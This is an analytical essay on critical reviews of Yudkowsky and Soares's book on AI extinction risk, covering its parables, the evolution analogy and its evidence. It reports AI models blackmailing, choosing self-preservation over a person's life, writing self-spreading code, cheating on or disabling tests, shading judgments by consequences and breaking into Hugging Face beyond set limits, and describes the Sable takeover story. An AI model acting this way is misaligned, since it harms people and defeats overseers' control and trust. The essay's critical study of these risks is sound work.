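The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes thinks the weak step is instead Chapter 3, where Yudkowsky and Soares have to show in about 2,500 words that an AI trained to be generally capable will come to want things. The reviewer treats the book's conclusion as depending on every step of its argument.

The book gives the example of a self-driving taxi. Fixed directions to the airport would work in only one city, so engineers would do better to train an AI that can map any city and plan its own route. The authors say an AI this adaptable must want to reach its destination. The reviewer replies that it may find a way round a closed road because its design produces that output, just as a chess program's design leads it to defend its queen. If the AI doesn't really want anything, it has no reason to resist being switched off.

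This objection partly misreads the book, which uses "want" only to describe behaviour, and a machine could be dangerous without any inner desire. But the reviewer also asks why general problem-solving should produce lasting goals that an AI would protect from change, and defining "want" by behaviour doesn't answer that question. A chess program, for example, plays to win each game but does nothing to stop its owner from deleting it.

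When the review was reposted in 2026, the reviewer added a note about newer evidence. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models judged the transcripts positively about 74 per cent of the time. When they were told that a positive judgment would lead to the punishment, the figure fell to 3 per cent for the same transcripts. The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing their judgments by the expected consequences, which is "not yet a goal" but a gesture towards one.

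A reader replied that there was already a clearer case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents pursued an aim well past the limits their makers had set, which makes the book's third chapter more believable than it was in 2025. The incident doesn't settle whether an AI would defend such an aim against later retraining.

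### Old objections and a changed world

Collier also complains that the authors answer the wrong critics. In Chapter 5, they reply to suggestions that a superintelligence might find humans useful, trade with them, keep them as pets or not care enough to kill them. She thinks some of the replies are good, but says people had raised all of these objections and received the same answers by 2008.

For a beginner's book, this isn't much of a fault, because a newcomer is likely to raise the same objections. It also isn't true of the whole book. In Chapter 11, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the plan to have AIs do the alignment research, which is close to MacAskill's proposal. They accept that AIs could help people see what is happening inside other AIs, but say that seeing a problem isn't the same as fixing it, and that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust. They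 also mention that there could be many superintelligences instead of one, and write that a story with thousands of them would end in the same place. This is more an assertion than an answer, and Collier asks why even the copies of Sable would all stay loyal to one another.

Buck Shlegeris, who recommends the book to lay readers, thinks it leaves out a different step. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after people have lived with fairly powerful AIs for years and researchers have often seen them misbehave. The authors must assume that none of this would change the outcome, and Shlegeris says they write almost nothing about that assumption. He thinks those years would offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

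Kraus finds the same problem in the Sable story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus, writing in 2025, called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague lasts for years. Kraus thinks this would be unrealistic even in 2025, and much more so in a world with AIs as capable as Sable.

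Mowshowitz replies that the authors accept that the world could change course, and deny only that it will do so soon or by default. He also says he can't see which changes Shlegeris expects, though Shlegeris names stronger AIs and more experienced researchers. Bensinger answers more directly that people debated for years whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer, and then companies connected their strongest models to the internet as fast as they could. He expects companies to keep patching each problem with minimal effort and moving on, even as the harms grow. The record gives him some support, but Shlegeris and the authors disagree about this prediction, and the printed book gives readers little sign of that disagreement.

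## Parables, evidence and the online supplement

Many reviewers thought Yudkowsky and Soares told stories where they should have given reasons, a more basic complaint than Collier's or Shlegeris's. Andrew Miller answered with a parable of his own, opening his review for Changing Lanes with the story of an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel in a desert ruin. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that a real, urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time", though he agreed with most of the book's individual statements.

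Some of these reviewers simply dislike the writing. Others think the stories hide a lack of argument or evidence. The second criticism is more serious, because an irritating book can still make a complete case.

### The hostile press

Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being trapped in a room with irritating college students on their first mushroom trip. These comparisons are mostly about style, with a jab at the authors. Gareth Watkins wrote in the New Statesman that it "is not a serious book" and that Yudkowsky had made the world "cheaper, sillier, and more Online", which judges Yudkowsky more than any argument in the book.

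Grace Byron, in the Washington Post, accepted that the authors are experts but thought they sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Byron objected mostly to their manner, but also made the substantive criticism that the book is a polemic with vague instructions, not a manual. That criticism seems fair to the printed text, though Mowshowitz says the authors use the online supplement to try to tell ordinary readers how to help.

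Adam Becker's review in the Atlantic is the one of these four that Yudkowsky and Soares most need to answer. He disliked the style, calling the book "tendentious and rambling", but he also said that they fail to make a scientific case based on evidence. He wrote that they are wrong but, unlike many people who make loud predictions about AI, not grifters.

Publishers Weekly was much milder, calling the book an "urgent clarion call". It found some parables and analogies less effective than others and said the book included very few opposing views. Having so few makes the book less rigorous, and people who recommend it also complain about this.

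Transformer's reviewer thought the parables often got their point across, but found the prose around them smug and tortuous. One parable begins by assuring readers that "nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable". The reviewer also thought the book explained the wrong things. It mentions chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) without explaining either properly, but spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl.

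Transformer's reviewer criticises the book's rigour as well as its style and readability, saying it makes too little use of the growing evidence that the fears it describes are coming true. Becker also finds the book short of evidence, though Transformer's reviewer thinks the evidence exists and would have helped.

### What the stories are meant to do

Barnett and colleagues make this complaint in the most detail. They examined Chapter 4, where the authors explain why training would give an AI the wrong goals, and counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about Mink, another of Galvanic's fictional AIs. They found effectively no research in the chapter showing that present methods produce AIs with alien motives. They also found the book hard to rebut, because it doesn't state its premises clearly and an extended metaphor can mean several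 things.

A story does no harm to an argument if the reasons are still on the page without it. The alien dialogue does no harm, because the authors then state plainly what they infer from it. It introduces the comparison with evolution, and its point is that an outsider who knew what natural selection favours would still have struggled to predict ice cream.

Mink is a harder case because Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a mechanism. Suppose a company trains an assistant to get cheerful responses from users and avoid angry ones. Training happens to produce mental machinery that steers the AI toward cheerful responses, but the AI doesn't come to care about cheerfulness itself. If it later becomes smarter and has more options, it will find things it likes better than cheerful users. This is an argument, and the Mink vignettes make it vivid, but they can't show that real training works this way,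 because Yudkowsky and Soares decide what happens to Mink. A reader who wonders whether the mechanism is real needs an experiment.

In a smaller comparison in Chapter 5, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI with strange goals wouldn't happen to fill the future with flourishing people, any more than humans happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. The comparison expresses a real argument, that very few of the things an AI might want would require happy humans. Collier objects that they treat the point as obvious and seem to resent having to defend it. Mowshowitz replies that it *is* obvious. Both could be right, since the argument is strong if an AI's goals are close to random and much weaker if training on human writing gives it something like human goals.

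Near the end, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, from 10 billion dollars to 50 billion, 250 billion and 1.25 trillion, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The parable illustrates well why companies might keep going despite the danger, but it assumes that there is a fatal rung, which the book has to establish elsewhere.

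Sable's story works reasonably well as an example of how an AI could take over, and the authors did some of the arithmetic. In its sixteen-hour run, Sable thinks a hundred vectors (lists of numbers) a second on each of 200,000 chips, or over a trillion in all. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all. The plot doesn't depend on these details. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a 40-minute video version, explains that they replaced Sable's single vast mind with many copies of something closer to a current model.

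The story is less useful as evidence that safeguards will fail. Galvanic's safeguards fail because the authors wrote them that way. In her comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier says this part of the book "is a parable, not an argument".

### Does the audience excuse it?

The book's defenders say critics are asking for a different book. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the book is deliberately non-technical and doesn't try to bring readers up to date on a decade of research. Mowshowitz adds that somebody like Pressman may not appreciate how hard it is to explain the subject to people who know nothing about it. Harms says the authors kept the book short by not defending the parts of their worldview that their thesis doesn't need. The writer Aella compares the critics to scientists who read a colleague's warning about an approaching asteroid and complain that the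 asteroid is really moving 20 per cent slower.

This is a good defence of teaching through parables and of leaving out technical disputes. It doesn't explain the lack of evidence, because experiments can be described without technical detail. A lay reader can follow an account of a real model that cheated on a test, probably more easily than a conversation between aliens. Beginners also need real cases the most, since they don't know enough to tell whether Mink resembles anything that exists. Aella's asteroid comparison assumes everyone already agrees that the danger is real, which many of the book's critics doubt.

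### The comparison with evolution

The book's most important analogy compares natural selection to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AIs. At each step, a program measures how far the AI's output is from the target, calculates which small change to each number inside the AI would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once.

Natural selection also makes small changes that improve a score, in this case how well genes spread. A taste for sugar helped when sugar came in berries, but it also led humans to ice cream and later to sweeteners with no calories. Nobody who knew only the score could have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that there will be no simple relationship between what a company thinks it is asking for, what the AI learns, which preferences the AI ends up with and how it satisfies them once it has more power. They conclude that the AI's preferences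 will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

The analogy supports that sentence's claim about prediction better than its other claim. An outcome can be hard to predict in detail and still be acceptable, so the authors need the further argument about prime numbers of stones to show that it would almost certainly be bad.

Barnett and colleagues accept that natural selection and gradient descent both work by repeated adjustment, but see no further similarity. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent directly changes every number in the network. In their view, evolution is like training a program that then trains a network, so odd quirks in the resulting network are unsurprising. They think gradient descent is closer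 to how a brain learns, and write that "you do get what you train for". For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

The difference they describe is real, and it weakens the analogy. Finer control over a network should make it easier to shape. But their example of the child has a similar problem, because a child has a human brain that is ready to absorb other people's morals, and whether an AI absorbs values in the same way is what's in dispute. People can also control a network's numbers precisely without knowing which ones make an AI honest and which only make it look honest to the people grading it.

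William MacAskill also thought the parallels with evolution were poor, although according to Mowshowitz he praised the book's analogies in general. One of his main points was that developers can test a model in a wide variety of environments, which evolution could not do with humans. A commenter on Bensinger's reply to him answered that developers can't test it in the environments that matter. This repeats the argument about the general and the coup and has the same limits.

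In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger (2025) agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but doubts that these would be enough in a race to build superintelligence. He points out that the book discusses the differences between evolution and engineering on pages 64 and 65. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 4* also lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions that the printed chapter covers, so the book did not overlook it.

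Bensinger says the analogy illustrates a specific point: the link between what a process trains for and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is complicated and depends on accidents. Researchers first noticed the problem by thinking about evolution, but he can state the argument without it:

1. Training for success tends to produce minds with many complex internal drives, which happen to balance out at success in training.
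2. Today's AIs show signs of such drives, including some very strange ones.
3. When companies correct bad behaviour, they seem to hide the drives instead of removing them, since they have almost no insight into the causes.

This version is clearer than the parables, and a newcomer could follow it. It also makes the argument much easier to test, because the second and third steps are claims about existing AIs. Critics can check those claims against how the AIs behave instead of arguing about whether networks resemble genomes.

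### Facts that count and facts that don't

Collier thinks the authors treat that evidence unfairly. In Asterisk, she calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because they include facts that support it and rely on pure reason when facts don't. Her example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. The authors cite Sydney as an AI that developed in an alien way. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that the authors don't mention how well companies have since dealt with this problem. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

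She also doubts that facts about modern AI affect the book's conclusion. The book emphasizes that engineers grow AIs instead of designing them, but she says Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AIs by hand. Harms disputes her account of Yudkowsky's old argument. As Harms remembers it, the argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them. If so, growing AIs is another way to fail at the same task, and Yudkowsky could consistently worry about both methods.

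Harms asks whether Collier really knows that Sydney was jealous, and doubts that it makes sense to call Sydney an agent. These doubts are reasonable, but they weaken the book's argument as much as Collier's. If nobody can say what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any, the episode is poor evidence for alien motives too. Harms is more convincing in denying that present techniques have solved the problem, since models still misbehave in ways that aren't openly hostile, such as quietly disabling the tests that check their code.

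The authors' fullest use of such evidence is in the online supplement. Barnett and colleagues quote six cases from it:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
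- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users extravagantly after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

According to the supplement, this is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness, but not if it were easy to make AIs nice.

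Barnett and his co-authors answer that every one of these behaviours is human, noting that Hitler was human too. They also say the behaviours are rare, and that AIs with roughly human motives would be no more alarming than the cleverer humans Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome.

They are right that the list doesn't establish alien drives, since an AI that learned from human writing could pick up blackmail and flattery from it. But the cases do support a weaker claim that is still important to the book. Companies don't reliably get what they train for, and no company wanted its chatbot to praise Hitler. Human motives aren't necessarily safe either. A reader of the Mechanize essay pointed out that a single person who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, probably for selfish reasons.

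Yudkowsky and Soares say the good behaviour in most chatbot conversations is weak evidence of kindness, because companies train an AI over and over until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any kindness this way. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a point, since nobody has trained the colleague thousands of times to share cookies. When a company trains hard for friendliness, a friendly answer is less informative than a hostile one that appears despite the training. But good behaviour must still be some evidence against their theory. Suppose their theory gave a 90 per cent chance that researchers would find cases like the six above, and the rival theory gave 60 per cent. Finding them would multiply the odds in favour of their theory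 by 1.5, but a long search that found nothing would have cut those odds to a quarter of their starting value. Yudkowsky and Soares should be able to say what kind of good behaviour would have lowered their confidence, and by how much. Until they do, the complaint that their theory can't fail a test is hard to dismiss.

Some readers reject the demand for data altogether. One commenter on the Mechanize essay wrote that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. On this view, it's silly to answer a prediction about future systems by saying that there is no evidence yet. That is generally correct, since engineers can calculate that a bridge will collapse before it does. But they trust the calculation because they have measured how steel behaves, and the book's premises about what training does to an AI need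 the same kind of support. Barnett and his co-authors make a modest request for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker AIs, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

Findings from 2026 show that such tests are possible, but the results are mixed. The agents that METR investigated in August, after an OpenAI evaluation, pursued aims that nobody had given them. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that some alignment training carried over to very different situations. Teaching older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misconduct on one test, while training on cases like the test itself improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This evidence gives decent support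 to the book's warning about shallow fixes, but less to its claim that an AI's goals would come out wrong however people trained it.

### Should a reviewer count the supplement?

The authors and their allies often answer complaints about the book by pointing to its online supplement. Transformer's reviewer asked why humans keep monkeys around if a superior species would eliminate the inferior one. A reader replied that the supplement answers the same question about horses, and that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages. The reader added that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect. That is a good answer, and it is short enough to have fitted in the book.

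The supplement also has more than the book on scenarios with several AIs. In a passage that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate or several will have comparable ability. A separate discussion covers the hope that competition between AIs would protect people. These passages make their position clearer and more modest, and show that critics are wrong to think they are committed to the view that a single AI will dominate.

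Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow AI progress to a plan to enslave unfriendly dragons. It wouldn't matter much how quickly the dragons grew up, because once mature they would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. A more specific problem is that people who put their hopes in gradual progress expect to use the extra time to change what the AIs want, and the analogy assumes without argument that this can't work. It also assumes without argument that the dragons would cooperate with one another, and critics question whether several AIs would do so.

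Whether these answers should count depends on what the reviewer is claiming. A reviewer who says that Yudkowsky and Soares have no reply to an objection should check the website first, but one who says that the book leaves a gap needn't, because the authors said that the printed text contains the entire core argument. A newcomer can understand the book's case without some of the supplement. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 12*, for example, discusses the objection that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk. But the authors need the reply about slow progress to show that every current plan would fail.

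The six cases also belong in the core argument, because they are the best support the authors offer for the claim that training goes wrong. Timing partly excuses their absence from the book. Most date from the spring and summer of 2025, when a book due out that September was probably close to printing. But Sydney was already two years old by then, and the authors could have made room for it, as they did for Chernobyl.
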